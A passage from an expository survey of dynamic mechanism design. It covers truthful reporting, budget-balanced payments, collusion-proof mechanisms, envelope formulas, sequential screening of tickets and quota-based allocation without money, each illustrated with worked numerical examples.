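Correlation between agents' types within the same round is less reliable. In one-round settings, Crémer and McLean showed that a designer can keep an agent truthful with bets on the others' reports. Liu changes the oil example so that firm B also has a signal in the first auction. Firm A learns beforehand whether that signal will tend to match its own or differ from it, and the designer has to ask firm A which it is. Firm A can lie about this, which leads the designer to set the wrong bets, and then profit from a second lie about the oil. Firm A cannot alter the link between its type and firm B's later survey, so that link does not have this problem.

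With no last round and enough correlation over time, similar payments could support any decision rule, which Liu considers somewhat unrealistic. The payments also rely on the assumptions that everyone knows the transition probabilities, and that agents are indifferent to risk, can pay any amount, and never collude or default. In the *Supplement* to the paper (2018), Liu adds that the basic version of the payments runs large deficits. Liu also covers types that evolve independently, for which payments like those of the dynamic pivot mechanism still work if each type is a single number and higher types consistently favour the same decisions.

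In Claudio Mezzetti's approach, first developed for a single decision, agents report their payoffs after the decision has taken effect. Firm B would drill and then report what the licence was worth, and firm A would receive that amount. Firm B has no reason either to lie or to be honest, since its report affects only firm A's payment. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) calls this a weak guarantee of truthfulness. *Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations* (He and Li, 2016) extends the approach to several rounds, for agents with independent types who each observe their own payoff from the previous round. Its mechanism is efficient and balances the budget in every round.

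## Balancing the payments when reports reveal information

The team mechanism pays out more than it collects, so somebody outside the group has to fund it. In a single round, AGV payments avoid this by using the others' expected values instead of their reported ones. Bergemann and Välimäki note that balancing the budget of a trade is more subtle when the parties learn their types at different times. Someone who reports late may already know what an earlier report revealed, in which case expectations formed before the start no longer match what that person knows.

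### A trade in which the buyer learns the seller's type

Athey and Segal illustrate the problem with a seller and a buyer who trade in two rounds. The seller privately knows θ₁, which is between 0 and 1, and supplying x units costs him x²/(2θ₁) in either round. A unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first round and θ₂ in the second, where θ₂ is between 0 and 2. She learns θ₂ only between the rounds. The efficient quantities are θ₁ in the first round and θ₁θ₂ in the second, because at those quantities the cost of one more unit equals its value. In the calculations below, all values in each range are equally likely, so E[θ₁] = 0.5 and E[θ₂²] = 4/3, and nobody discounts the second round.

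Under AGV payments, the buyer pays the cost that her report can be expected to cause the seller. If she reports r₂, the part of this cost that depends on her report is ½E[θ₁]r₂², which the designer calculates from the average seller. But she has already taken delivery of θ₁ units, so she knows which seller she faces. Her second-round payoff is

θ₂ × θ₁r₂ − ½E[θ₁]r₂²

This is highest where θ₁θ₂ = E[θ₁]r₂, so her best report is r₂ = θ₁θ₂/E[θ₁]. She reports truthfully only if the seller's θ₁ equals its mean, E[θ₁].

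Suppose θ₁ = 0.6 and θ₂ = 1. If the buyer reports θ₂ truthfully, she gets 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. If she reports 1.2, she gets 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36, a gain of 0.01. The seller loses 0.022, because his cost rises by 0.132 and her payment rises by only 0.11. If θ₁ were 0.4, she would report 0.8 and they would trade too little.

The designer could instead charge her the seller's actual cost, calculated from his report r₁. The part of her payment that depends on her report is then ½r₁r₂², and her payoff θ₂r₁r₂ − ½r₁r₂² is highest at r₂ = θ₂, whatever the seller reported. The buyer therefore reports truthfully, but to balance the budget her payment must go to the seller, whose own report r₁ affects how much she pays.

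He already receives the buyer's expected value over both rounds, which is r₁(1 + 4/3). If he also receives the cost that the designer attributes to him, which averages half as much, his expected payoff is

(7/2)r₁ − (7/6)r₁²/θ₁

and his best report is 1.5θ₁, or 1 if that is lower. With θ₁ = 0.6, he reports 0.9 and expects 1.575 instead of 1.4. A higher θ₁ makes each unit cheaper, but it also leads to more trade, so his total cost at the efficient quantities goes up, and with it the buyer's payment.

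### Paying for the change that a report causes

Athey and Segal's solution is to pay each agent the *change* in the others' expected payoff that the agent's latest report causes, and to charge that payment to the others. Just before the buyer reports, the seller's expected second-round cost is ½r₁E[θ₂²]. Her report turns it into ½r₁r₂². She therefore pays the difference:

½r₁(r₂² − E[θ₂²])

The subtracted term does not depend on r₂, so the buyer has the same reason to be truthful as when she paid the actual cost. If she is honest, her payment averages zero for every r₁ the seller could report, so he cannot expect to gain from it. The rest of his payoff is (7/3)r₁ minus his cost, which is highest at r₁ = θ₁. With θ₁ = 0.6 and θ₂ = 1, the seller pays the buyer 0.1 because her report was lower than expected. With θ₂ = 1.5, she pays him 0.275.

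When an agent reports honestly, the designer's forecast of everyone else's payoff may rise or fall, but the expected change is zero. The same is true of a good weather forecast. If a forecaster expected to raise her temperature forecast tomorrow, she would raise it today. A sequence whose next value is always expected to equal its current value is called a martingale.

In the general mechanism, let hₜ be the public history at the start of round t, and let Sᵢ be the total value that agents other than i get over all rounds, discounted to round t. The incentive payment to agent i is

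γᵢₜ = E[Sᵢ | hₜ, rᵢₜ] − E[Sᵢ | hₜ]

where both expectations assume that reports so far are true and that everyone will be honest from then on. As under AGV payments, the other n − 1 agents share the cost equally, so agent i's net payment is

pᵢₜ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ γⱼₜ − γᵢₜ

with the sum over everyone except i. The payments therefore sum to zero in every round. (In the trading example, the seller's payment differs from this formula by a constant, which has no effect on his incentives.)

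An agent's own γ's also give the right incentives when the agent reports many times. Suppose everyone except i is honest. Each round, i's report changes the forecast of Sᵢ, and i receives the change. The others' reports from the same round then change the forecast again, but by zero on average. So the forecast at the end of i's turn equals, on average, the forecast at the start of i's next turn. When i's payments are added up over the rounds, the intermediate forecasts cancel on average, leaving the others' final total value minus the forecast from before the first round. This is the team payment less a constant. No plan of lies beats honesty in the team mechanism, so none does here. Athey and Segal prove the result for any mechanism in which truth is a Bayesian equilibrium, efficient or not, by replacing Sᵢ with the agent's total payment in the original mechanism.

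Both steps require independent types, because the designer's forecast of an honest agent must stay correct when another agent lies. Suppose instead that θ₂ tends to be high when θ₁ is high, so that θ₂² averages 4/3 if θ₁ is 0.6 and 1 if θ₁ is 0.5. If a seller with θ₁ = 0.6 reports 0.5, the designer expects θ₂² to average 1 when it actually averages 4/3. The buyer's payment to the seller then averages ½ × 0.5 × (4/3 − 1), or about 0.08, when it should average zero.

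Balancing the payments also weakens incentive compatibility. Truthful reporting is periodic ex post optimal in the team mechanism. In the balanced version it remains optimal when all past reports are public, but an agent who also saw the others' *current* reports would, like the AGV buyer, face payments based on expectations she knew to be out of date.

### Whether agents would stay

Nothing so far ensures that agents want to take part. When θ₁ = 0.6, the buyer pays the seller 1.4 in the first round, which covers both rounds, so the seller has only costs left in the second. If θ₂ = 1, for example, he spends 0.3 on production and pays back 0.1. He loses 0.4 by staying whatever the value of θ₂, so he would do better to leave.

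Since reporting incentives depend only on the total payment, the designer could have the buyer hold back two thirds of r₁ (0.4 for an honest seller) until the second round. The seller would then break even in the second round by staying. But he could also claim θ₁ = 1, deliver one unit at a cost of 0.83, collect 1.67 and leave with a profit of 0.83, more than the 0.70 he makes by being honest and staying. The truthfulness proof does not cover deviations in which an agent misreports and then leaves.

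If there is a last round, or if agents are impatient, an efficient mechanism with a balanced budget may be unable to attract every type. Athey and Segal cite known examples from one-round trade. They therefore study relationships with no last round and no outside enforcement. Agents choose the decisions and make the payments themselves, and if anyone visibly departs from the plan, cooperation ends for good.

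Agents will follow such a plan if the largest payment anyone must make is smaller than the value of continuing. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a round to an agent who has to pay 20 today. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future is worth 9 and she refuses, while with 0.99 it is worth 99 and she pays. But the payments depend on expected future values, so they may also grow as agents become more patient. Whether they do depends on how long a report matters. If today's type has little bearing on types in the distant future, one report shifts the others' expected total value by a limited amount, however patient everyone is. If types are fixed, one report can affect every later round, and the payment can grow as fast as the value of cooperation.

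Athey and Segal prove that sufficiently patient agents can sustain efficient decisions under these conditions:

- There are finitely many types and decisions, and the rules for payoffs and type changes are the same in every round.
- Values are private and types are independent.
- Each agent can withdraw, and nobody gains or loses anything once the others have withdrawn.
- Under the efficient rule, the long-run pattern of types does not depend on where they started, and it yields a positive total value on average.

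The last condition rules out types that never change.

### Blue, Red and Green

Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, argues that the trading example hides a weakness because it has only two agents. In his example, Blue and Red each get a type, HIGH or LOW, and the designer then decides YES or NO. NO gives everyone 0. YES gives Blue and Red 4 each if their own type is HIGH and 1 if it is LOW, and costs a third agent, Green, 6. YES is therefore efficient only if both are HIGH. Before the last round, Blue and Red each report the probability that they will be HIGH.

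YES brings Red 4 and costs Green 6, so it costs the agents other than Blue a net 2. If Blue raises his reported probability, the balanced team mechanism therefore charges him 2 × (Red's *previous* report) × (the increase), and it pays him at the same rate if he lowers it. Csóka compares this to trading a good whose price depends on Red's last report, so the price is zero when that report was 0.

Suppose there are two rounds and both probabilities start at ½. In round one, each agent learns a new probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and averages ½. In round two, each learns the type itself. Suppose Red reports 0 in round one. Reporting HIGH then costs Blue nothing, and YES is worth at least 1 to him, so he does at least as well as by telling the truth. If Red's 0 was honest, she is LOW and the answer will be NO anyway. If it was false, Blue may gain. Red can reason the same way about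 Blue, so each has a motive to report a false 0 in round one. The table gives Blue's expected payoff with three agents.

| Blue's strategy | Red is truthful | Red exploits a 0 | Red feigns a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit: truth, but HIGH after Red reports 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Feign: 0 first, then HIGH if Red also reported 0, otherwise truth | 1 | 2 | 2.75 |

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Exploiting weakly dominates truth, so suppose both agents discard truth. Feigning then beats exploiting in both remaining columns. Once they discard exploiting too, both report 0 and then HIGH, and the designer always chooses YES. The three agents' total expected payoff is −1, compared with 0.5 under honesty, and Green's expected payoff falls from −1.5 to −6.5.

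Honesty is still an equilibrium here, so Athey and Segal's theorem stands. But the example undermines the reason to expect that equilibrium, because a truthful agent gives up possible gains and gets nothing in return. Csóka also gives a four-round version that doesn't depend on reports of exactly 0, since honest probabilities stay between 10% and 90% until the last round. Heavy penalties enforce the truth in some rounds, but Blue's first report still ends up false. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues, shows that the dynamic pivot mechanism can have the same problem, in that only inefficient equilibria may remain after weakly dominated strategies are deleted.

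Information leaks are a more practical worry, and this part of the criticism does not rely on deleting strategies. Suppose there are more rounds, Red's last report was 0.50, and Blue gets a hint that her probability is now 0.51, which will raise the price of a unit from 1 to 1.02. Blue can overstate his own probability by 0.5 in this round and correct it in the next, for a profit of 0.01. Because the decision comes only at the end, he loses nothing by lying in between. Csóka argues that even a small chance of such hints makes Blue and Red alternate between high and low reports in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Independence of types therefore has to cover everything an agent knows, including any evidence that one agent could show another about past types.

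Outsiders pay for these manoeuvres. If Blue and Red both alternate between reporting 1 and 0, each receives 2 whenever they drop to 0, and Green pays half of each sum. With only two agents, Red pays whatever Blue receives. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, therefore notes that with two agents the balanced team mechanism is robust in the sense described next.

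### Settling each effect between the agents concerned

In Csóka's alternative, the guaranteed utility mechanism, the designer instead processes a round's reports one at a time, taking into account those already processed. Each agent affected by a report settles directly with the agent who made it. If Blue's report raises Red's expected payoff by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays Blue 15 and Blue pays Green 5, so Blue receives a net 10. In the balanced team mechanism, Blue would also receive 10, but Red and Green would each pay 5 of it, leaving Green 10 worse off in total.

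An honest agent's expected payoff, including payments already made, does not change on average when she learns about her own type. When someone else's report changes it, the payment exactly offsets the change. She can therefore count on her initial expected payoff whatever the others do, even if they all conspire. These guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest total the group can reach, so a coalition cannot gain at the expense of honest outsiders. Csóka calls a strategy profile with these properties a guaranteed utility equilibrium. Csóka and colleagues conclude that all Nash equilibria of the mechanism give the same payoffs, and that it still works if agents observe one another's true past types.

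Blue and Red's trick stops working when the designer averages over the possible orders of processing, because Blue's price then depends on the mean of Red's last report and her current one. If Blue and Red both alternate between 0 and 1, that mean is always ½, so Blue buys and sells at the same price.

A one-round example from Csóka shows the difference from AGV payments. Three agents each value a project at −6 or 10 with equal probability, and it goes ahead if at least two report 10. The table gives an honest agent's payoff, averaged over her two types.

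| The other two report | AGV payments | Guaranteed utility mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 and −6 | 5 | 3 |
| −6 and −6 | 1 | 3 |

Both rules give agent 3 an average payoff of 3 if the others are honest, but under AGV payments agents 1 and 2 can lower it to 1 by always reporting 10. Suppose their types are −6 and 10. If both claim 10 instead of reporting honestly, they get 6 between them rather than 1 if agent 3's report is −6, and 4 rather than 3 if it is 10. They can then split the gain.

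The alternative's payments depend on the starting types, which everyone, including the designer, must know. Csóka considers this the one weakness he did not resolve. The balanced team mechanism requires the same knowledge, but the unbalanced one does not. The alternative also requires that nobody can learn an agent's new type before she has had the chance to report it. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) removes the need for known probabilities when the designer repeatedly allocates a single good, but its mechanism achieves only about 87% of the maximum total utility.

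### How much risk the payments create

Many balanced payment rules offer these guarantees, and *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* studies which of them expose honest agents to the least risk. It first gives a test for whether a balanced rule offers the guarantees. If every sequence of types is possible, the rule does so exactly when an honest agent's expected payoff at the start of a round is the same whatever the others report in that round. The column of threes in the table above passes this test, and the AGV column fails it.

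Averaging the guaranteed utility payments over all orders of the agents minimises the sum of the variances of their payoffs, provided there is no public news. If there is, agents must also share its effects to minimise that sum. Suppose a public coin toss decides which of two agents wins 10 from the other. The averaged rule makes no payments because the result doesn't depend on reports, so each agent gains or loses 10. Having the winner pay the loser 10 removes this risk without affecting anyone's incentives.

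A different rule minimises the variance of the payments themselves. In the paper's example, agents allocate a calf to whoever reports the highest value, and values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Agents | Payment rule | Variance of payments (sum) | Variance of payoffs (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AGV, which here also has the steadiest payments | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Steadiest payoffs | 0.139 | 0.050 |
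| 3 | AGV, without guarantees | 0.161 | 0.145 |
| 3 | Steadiest payments with guarantees | 0.174 | 0.122 |
| 3 | Steadiest payoffs with guarantees | 0.265 | 0.032 |

With three agents, guarding against collusion raises the variance of payments by at least 8% over AGV. An agent who cares about her final payoff rather than the size of the transfers would still prefer either guaranteed rule, since her payoff varies less under both. These comparisons assume that agents in a round report simultaneously. The paper does not claim that its minimising rules keep their guarantees when agents report one after another.

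## Which decision rules truthful reporting can support

Groves-style payments support truthful reporting over several rounds because they give every agent the same goal as a designer who wants efficiency. A seller who wants revenue has a different goal, and a hospital or school may be unable to charge. With payments, the decision rules that truthful reporting can support depend on how strongly an agent's current type affects its later types. Without payments, they depend on which lies a long record of reports would reveal.

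### The envelope formula

Suppose a buyer's type θₜ is the value she places on a unit of some good in round t, and her type in the next round is a share γ of θₜ plus a random shock. If two buyers start with types 0.5 and 0.4 and receive the same shocks, then with γ = 0.5 their types differ by 0.1 in the first round, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third.

The buyer with 0.5 can imitate the other one throughout. She reports 0.4 at first, and later she reports her true type minus the remaining gap. She then gets the same units for the same payments but values each unit more. If the buyer with 0.4 receives one unit in each of three rounds and nobody discounts, the imitator ends up 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175 better off than the buyer she imitates. In a truthful mechanism, honesty must therefore give her at least this advantage. The buyer with 0.4 can imitate upwards in the same way, which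 puts a ceiling on the advantage. As the two types move closer together, the floor and the ceiling meet. They then fix the rate at which the buyer's expected payoff V rises with her first type:

dV/dθ₁ = E[x₁ + δγx₂ + δ²γ²x₃ + …]

where xₜ is the quantity she gets in round t. Pavan, Segal and Toikka prove the general version, which economists call the envelope formula:

dV/dθ₁ = E[Σ δᵗ⁻¹ Iₜ ∂v(xₜ, θₜ)/∂θₜ]

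The derivative on the right is the direct effect in round t, or how much more the agent values that round's decision when her type in that round rises slightly. The weight Iₜ, called the impulse response, measures how far the type in round t moves when the first type rises slightly and the shocks stay the same. In the example, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on. Under some smoothness conditions, the formula must hold whenever truthful reporting is interim optimal, and a corresponding formula holds starting from each later round.

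For other Markov processes, let F be the probability that the next type is at most some value, given the current type, and let f be the density. The impulse response is then the product over the rounds of −(∂F/∂θₜ₋₁)/f. Each factor is how much the next type changes per unit change in the current type if its rank among the possible draws stays the same, so that a median draw remains a median draw. Baron and Besanko used a two-round version in 1984 and interpreted it as a measure of how informative the first type is about the second. Pavan, Segal and Toikka prefer the term "impulse response", from time-series statistics. If the second type equals the first plus normally distributed noise, the impulse response is 1 however large the noise is, although more noise makes the first type a worse predictor of the second.

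The formula does not contain the payments, so two truthful mechanisms with the same decision rule give each first type the same expected payoff, up to a constant. If there is only one agent, the decision rule also determines the discounted total she pays for each sequence of types, up to a single constant.

### A seller who wants revenue

A seller's expected profit is the total gain from trade minus the buyer's payoff, so the envelope formula shows what each decision costs the seller. Suppose the first type is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer with type 0 gets a payoff of 0. If the seller supplies one more unit in round t to buyers with first type θ₁, the slope of V at θ₁ increases by γᵗ⁻¹ before discounting. This raises the payoff of every buyer with a higher first type, who make up a share 1 − θ₁ of all buyers. The seller therefore treats each unit as if it cost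 an extra (1 − θ₁)γᵗ⁻¹. With a first type of 0.4 and γ = 0.5, this extra cost is 0.6 in the first round, 0.3 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

In an example by Pavan, Segal and Toikka, a unit is worth a + θₜ to the buyer, and x units cost the seller x²/2. The efficient quantity is a + θₜ, and the seller's best quantity is that amount minus the extra cost. In the table, a = 1 and the buyer's types turn out to be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

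| Round | Type | Efficient quantity | Seller's quantity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 0.15 |

The later types change the quantities but not the distortion, which depends only on the first type and the round. Bergemann and Välimäki explain that the distortion fades for most random processes because today's type is a poor predictor of types far in the future. The seller therefore has less and less reason to distort, and trade converges to the efficient level. If γ were 1, the distortion would stay at 0.6 in every round. It can grow from one round to the next if a small difference in today's type leads to a larger difference in tomorrow's.

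The buyer profits only from what she knows when she signs the contract. Pavan, Segal and Toikka note, following Eső and Szentes, that a given decision rule costs the seller the same whether or not the seller can observe the later shocks. But a seller who observes them can use more decision rules while keeping reports truthful, because the buyer has fewer ways to lie.

### Why small lies are not a sufficient test

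The envelope formula comes from comparing neighbouring types, and a mechanism can satisfy it even when every lie leaves the agent better off than the truth. Suppose a one-round mechanism gives 1 − r units and r²/2 in money to an agent who reports r, and each unit is worth the agent's type. An honest agent of type θ gets θ(1 − θ) + θ²/2. This payoff rises with θ at the rate 1 − θ, which is the quantity she receives, as the formula requires.

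The rule gives fewer units to agents who value them more, and no payments can make truthful reporting optimal under such a rule. Here, an agent of type 0.4 gets 0.32 by telling the truth, 0.32005 by reporting 0.41, and 0.445 by reporting 0.9. In general, a lie of size d gains her d²/2, so the truth is her worst report. For tiny lies the gain is negligible even relative to the size of the lie, which makes the payoff flat around the truth. A designer who checks only for this flatness will wrongly approve the mechanism.

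In one round with a single quantity, the remedy is simple: the quantity must never fall as the type rises. Over several rounds, one report can affect the quantities in all later rounds, and some may rise while others fall. Pavan, Segal and Toikka's condition for this case is integral monotonicity. Take a true type θ and a false report r, and let s run over the types between them. Let D(s) be the rate at which the payoff of an honest agent rises with her type at s. Let Dʳ(s) be the same rate for an agent who reports r in this round whatever her type is, and then reports honestly. The condition is

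∫ [D(s) − Dʳ(s)] ds ≥ 0

with the integral running from r to θ. An agent whose type really is r gets the same payoff either way, because her report of r is true. The integral adds up how the two payoffs diverge as the true type moves from r to θ, so it equals the payoff from honesty minus the payoff from the lie.

In Markov environments, payments can make truthful reporting interim optimal exactly when this inequality holds in every round, after every truthful history and for every possible lie. The one-stage deviation principle then implies that agents cannot gain by lying in several rounds either.

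When each unit is worth the agent's type, D is the expected sum of the quantities, weighted by discounting and the impulse responses. Payments can support the rule if this weighted sum never falls as the report rises. Suppose there is no discounting, and a higher first report lowers the first quantity by 0.1 for every 0.3 it adds to the second. With γ = 0.5, the weighted sum changes by −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05, so payments can support the rule. With γ = 0.2, it changes by −0.04, so they cannot. If decisions don't influence types and the weighted sum rises along every possible path of types, rather than just on average, truthful reporting can be periodic ex post optimal, and the designer can publish all reports.

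The rule a revenue-maximizing seller would like to use can fail this test. Battaglini and Lamba pointed to buyers whose type usually stays the same between rounds but is occasionally drawn afresh. The first type affects the second only when the two are equal, so the seller would distort the second quantity only in that case. A buyer who reported 0.4 twice would get 0.8 units in the second round, as in the table's first row, while one who reported 0.4 and then 0.39 would get 1.39. Because a higher type would receive much less than a slightly lower one, no payments can keep the buyer honest. The seller then has to find the best rule among those that pass the test, which is much harder to calculate.

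### Selling tickets in two steps

The smallest dynamic case has two rounds. A customer starts with partial information about how much she will value a good, then learns her value in the second round, which is the only round in which the seller supplies the good. Economists call this sequential screening, and Courty and Li studied it in 2000 as a problem of advance ticket sales. The customer's first type, meaning what she privately knows in the first round, can be how uncertain she is about her value rather than how much she expects to value the good.

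Suppose a railway sells seats for a journey in June, and each seat costs it 40. Half the travellers are steady and will value the trip at either 90 or 30. The other half are unsettled and will value it at either 110 or 10. For each kind, the two values are equally likely, so every traveller expects to value the trip at 60. In May each traveller knows only which kind she is.

If the railway waits until June and sets one price, it does best to charge 90. Half the travellers buy, and it earns 25 per traveller on average. In May it can instead offer two tickets:

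- a ticket for 60 without a refund
- a ticket for 75 with a refund of 40

A steady traveller buys the cheap ticket and breaks even. An unsettled traveller buys the other ticket, travels if the trip is worth 110 to her, and otherwise takes the refund, so the ticket is worth ½ × 110 + ½ × 40 = 75 to her on average. Neither gains by switching tickets. The railway earns 20 from each steady traveller and 35 from each unsettled one, or 27.5 on average. In a direct mechanism, choosing a ticket corresponds to making the first report, and requesting a refund corresponds to reporting a low value in June.

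Steady travellers now make the trip even when it is worth only 30 to them, less than it costs. The railway could avoid this waste by selling them a ticket for 65 with a refund of 40, earning 25 from each. But this ticket is worth 75 to an unsettled traveller, so the railway would have to cut the price of her own ticket by 10 to keep her from switching, and its average profit would fall back to 25. Refusing refunds to steady travellers is profitable because it deters unsettled travellers from buying the same ticket.

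The railway supplies too much, whereas the seller in the previous example supplied too little, because the impulse responses differ. Moving from steady to unsettled raises the high value by 20 but lowers the low value by 20, so the response is negative for low draws. Pavan, Segal and Toikka show that a negative response leads to an upward distortion, and they trace this result to Courty and Li's case where a change in the first type spreads the later values around a fixed point.

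### Quotas in place of payments

A designer who can't charge for a report today can make it reduce what the agent can get later. In the earlier example of the free car, worth 12 to Ann as an H and 8 as an L, she would report H every week if nothing stopped her. If a quota requires her to report H in exactly half of the weeks, she has a reason to save her H reports for weeks when she is H.

The quota also forces some false reports, because Ann's needs will not always match it. Over two weeks with equally likely types, she is H both times or L both times with probability ½, and then has to misreport once, so on average 25% of her reports are false. Over n weeks, the expected share of false reports is C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the weeks.

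| Weeks | Reports that the quota makes false |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many weeks cut it to about a tenth. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) used such quotas to link many copies of a decision and found that the loss compared with the efficient outcome shrinks at this rate, as Guo and Hörner (2015) report in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's model, the agent knows all her types at the start. With two types and no discounting, this foresight makes no difference under a quota, because Ann never regrets claiming the car as an H, and she never regrets declining it as an L as long as enough weeks remain to use up her claims.

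### Lies that leave the record unchanged

A quota does not rule out every lie. Ann could report H whenever she is L and L whenever she is H, and the frequencies would still look right. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* defines such undetectable deviations precisely. Let f(θ) be the share of rounds in which the agent's type is θ, and let σ(θ′|θ) be the probability that she reports θ′ when it is θ. The reporting strategy σ is undetectable if, for every θ′,

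Σ f(θ)σ(θ′|θ) = f(θ′)

where the sum runs over all types θ. The swap is undetectable but costs Ann 4 for each H week in which she gives up the car for an L week. If the designer wanted to give her the car only as an L, the same swap would gain her 4 each time, and no inspection of her record could prevent it.

With more than two types, checking swaps is not enough. Suppose an agent's type is A, B or C with equal probability, and the designer wants to choose decision a for type A, b for B and c for C. The table shows what each decision is worth to each type.

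| Type | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Swapping the reports of two types never benefits the agent, because she gains 1 when she is one type and loses 2 when she is the other. But if she reports B when she is A, C when she is B, and A when she is C, she still makes each report a third of the time and gets 6 in every round instead of 5.

Payments can't support this rule either. Type A is honest only if b costs at least 1 more than a, type B only if c costs at least 1 more than b, and type C only if a costs at least 1 more than c. Together, these conditions require the price of a to be at least 3 more than itself, which is impossible.

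Cyclical monotonicity is the condition that excludes such cycles. It requires that, for any list of types arranged in a circle, the total value when each type gets its own decision is at least the total when each gets the next type's decision. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), citing a 1987 result by Rochet, explains that payments that make truth optimal exist exactly when a rule meets this condition. The condition is necessary because the payments cancel when one adds up the incentive constraints around the circle. To show that it is sufficient with finitely many types, one can give a starting type a payoff of 0 and every other type the largest total gain from any chain of imitations that leads from the starting type to it, where each type in the chain takes the previous type's decision. This largest total is finite because, if no circle is profitable, going around one never adds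 to the total. Payments that yield these payoffs leave no type with a reason to imitate another.

*Convex Choice* (2024) cites a theorem by Saks and Yu for agents whose value is a weighted sum of a decision's features, with the weights as their type. If every mixture of two possible types is also possible, a designer can tell whether truthful reporting can support a decision rule by comparing types only two at a time. The theorem doesn't cover the example above, because there are no types between A, B and C.

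The same cycles determine what a long record can enforce. If Ann reports B in some rounds when she is A, she must report something other than B in equally many rounds when she is B. Following these replacements eventually leads back to A. Every undetectable deviation therefore breaks down into cycles of false reports, and it can be profitable only if at least one cycle is. Conversely, if some cycle is profitable, the agent can follow it in a small share of the rounds without changing how often each report appears. According to *Credible Persuasion* (2022), Rahman used a duality theorem from optimal transport in 2010 to prove that truth is optimal under quotas exactly when payments exist that would make it optimal.

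### What a long record can enforce

*Calibrated Mechanism Design* applies this to a mechanism that never ends. A single, infinitely patient agent draws a new, independent type each round, and the designer can use the whole history of reports. If the designer has no private information, a decision rule is implementable if and only if the agent cannot profit from any undetectable deviation and does at least as well on average as she would by staying out. The average is enough because the designer can permanently exclude an agent who leaves once, so the agent can't skip only the bad rounds.

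The mechanism used to prove this result does not force an honest agent to lie. It runs in blocks of random length. In the first phase of a block, decisions follow the agent's reports. In the second, the designer simulates reports to bring the block's frequencies back, on average, to where they should be, so an unlucky run of types distorts the decisions rather than the agent's reports.

Keeping a record of past reports doesn't let a designer who can charge money support any more decision rules, because a rule can be supported exactly when it is cyclically monotone, with or without the record. Without payments, the designer can rely on the agent's patience instead. In the limit, as the agent becomes perfectly patient, this supports every rule that payments could support in a single round, provided the agent is willing to stay.

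The paper proves that a designer who uses the agent's history can relax the agent's incentive constraints but can't hide more from her than a designer who repeats one fixed mechanism. In an example from the paper, a buyer values a good at ½ or 1, and only the seller knows whether demand is low or high, which are equally likely. The buyer's value is 1 with probability ⅓ if demand is low and ⅔ if it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high. In a single round, a buyer with value ½ thinks high demand has probability ⅓ and expects to pay ½, while a buyer with value 1 thinks it has probability ⅔ and expects to pay 1. Both break even, so the seller captures the whole gain from trade. If the demand state stays the same and the seller repeats the offer, a buyer who has paid 3/2 once knows the price will be 3/2 again and won't come back.

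Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2022), in *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games*, let agents declare how often each of their types occurs, so the designer doesn't have to know this. They have electricity markets in mind, where a customer may not know today how much consumption she can cut tomorrow. She declares a probability distribution over her types once and then reports her type every day. Her basic charge is a pivot payment based on the declared distributions. She also pays a penalty on any day when the frequencies of her reports so far differ too much from the ones she declared.

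In this mechanism, truthful reporting is optimal for each participant whatever the others do, as long as none of the others uses a strategy that risks their own bankruptcy. A participant still counts as truthful if they lie on some days, provided the share of those days shrinks to zero, because so few lies don't affect a long-run average.

### The right to claim units in a row

Quotas come close to the efficient outcome when there are many rounds and agents are patient, but they are not the best mechanism when an agent discounts future payoffs. Guo and Hörner find the best mechanism for a designer who must decide in each round whether to supply a unit that can't be stored. The agent always wants the unit, but it is worth its cost only if her value is high.

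They mention nurses answering alarms, since patients like attention whether or not they need it. Suppose a visit costs 5 and is worth 6 to a patient with a serious problem and 4 to anyone else. The problem is serious in 60% of rounds, independently of the past, and the discount factor is 0.95. The patient holds a right to claim some number of visits in a row with no questions asked. In each round she claims a visit or declines it, and the right changes as follows:

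| Right before the round | After claiming | After declining |
|---|---|---|
| 17 visits in a row | 16 | 17.9 |
| 3 visits in a row | 2 | 2.9 |

A fraction stands for a chance of one more visit. The designer sets the new right so that a patient without a serious problem is indifferent between claiming and declining. A patient with a serious problem then prefers to claim, so every visit goes to someone who needs it. If the run is long, an extra visit at its end is so far off that the patient needs almost two of them to make up for a visit worth 4 now. If the run is short, the extra visit comes soon and will be worth 5.2 on average, so 0.9 of a visit is enough, and a patient with only 3 visits ends up with fewer even if she declines.

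Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, call this right a "quantified entitlement." Unlike a quota, it doesn't fix the total number of units, so the total can vary with how many high-value rounds the agent has. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the loss from private information shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, compared with √(1 − δ) for quotas. This gain depends on the agent learning her values over time. If she knew them all at the start, even the best mechanism would only achieve the √(1 − δ) rate.

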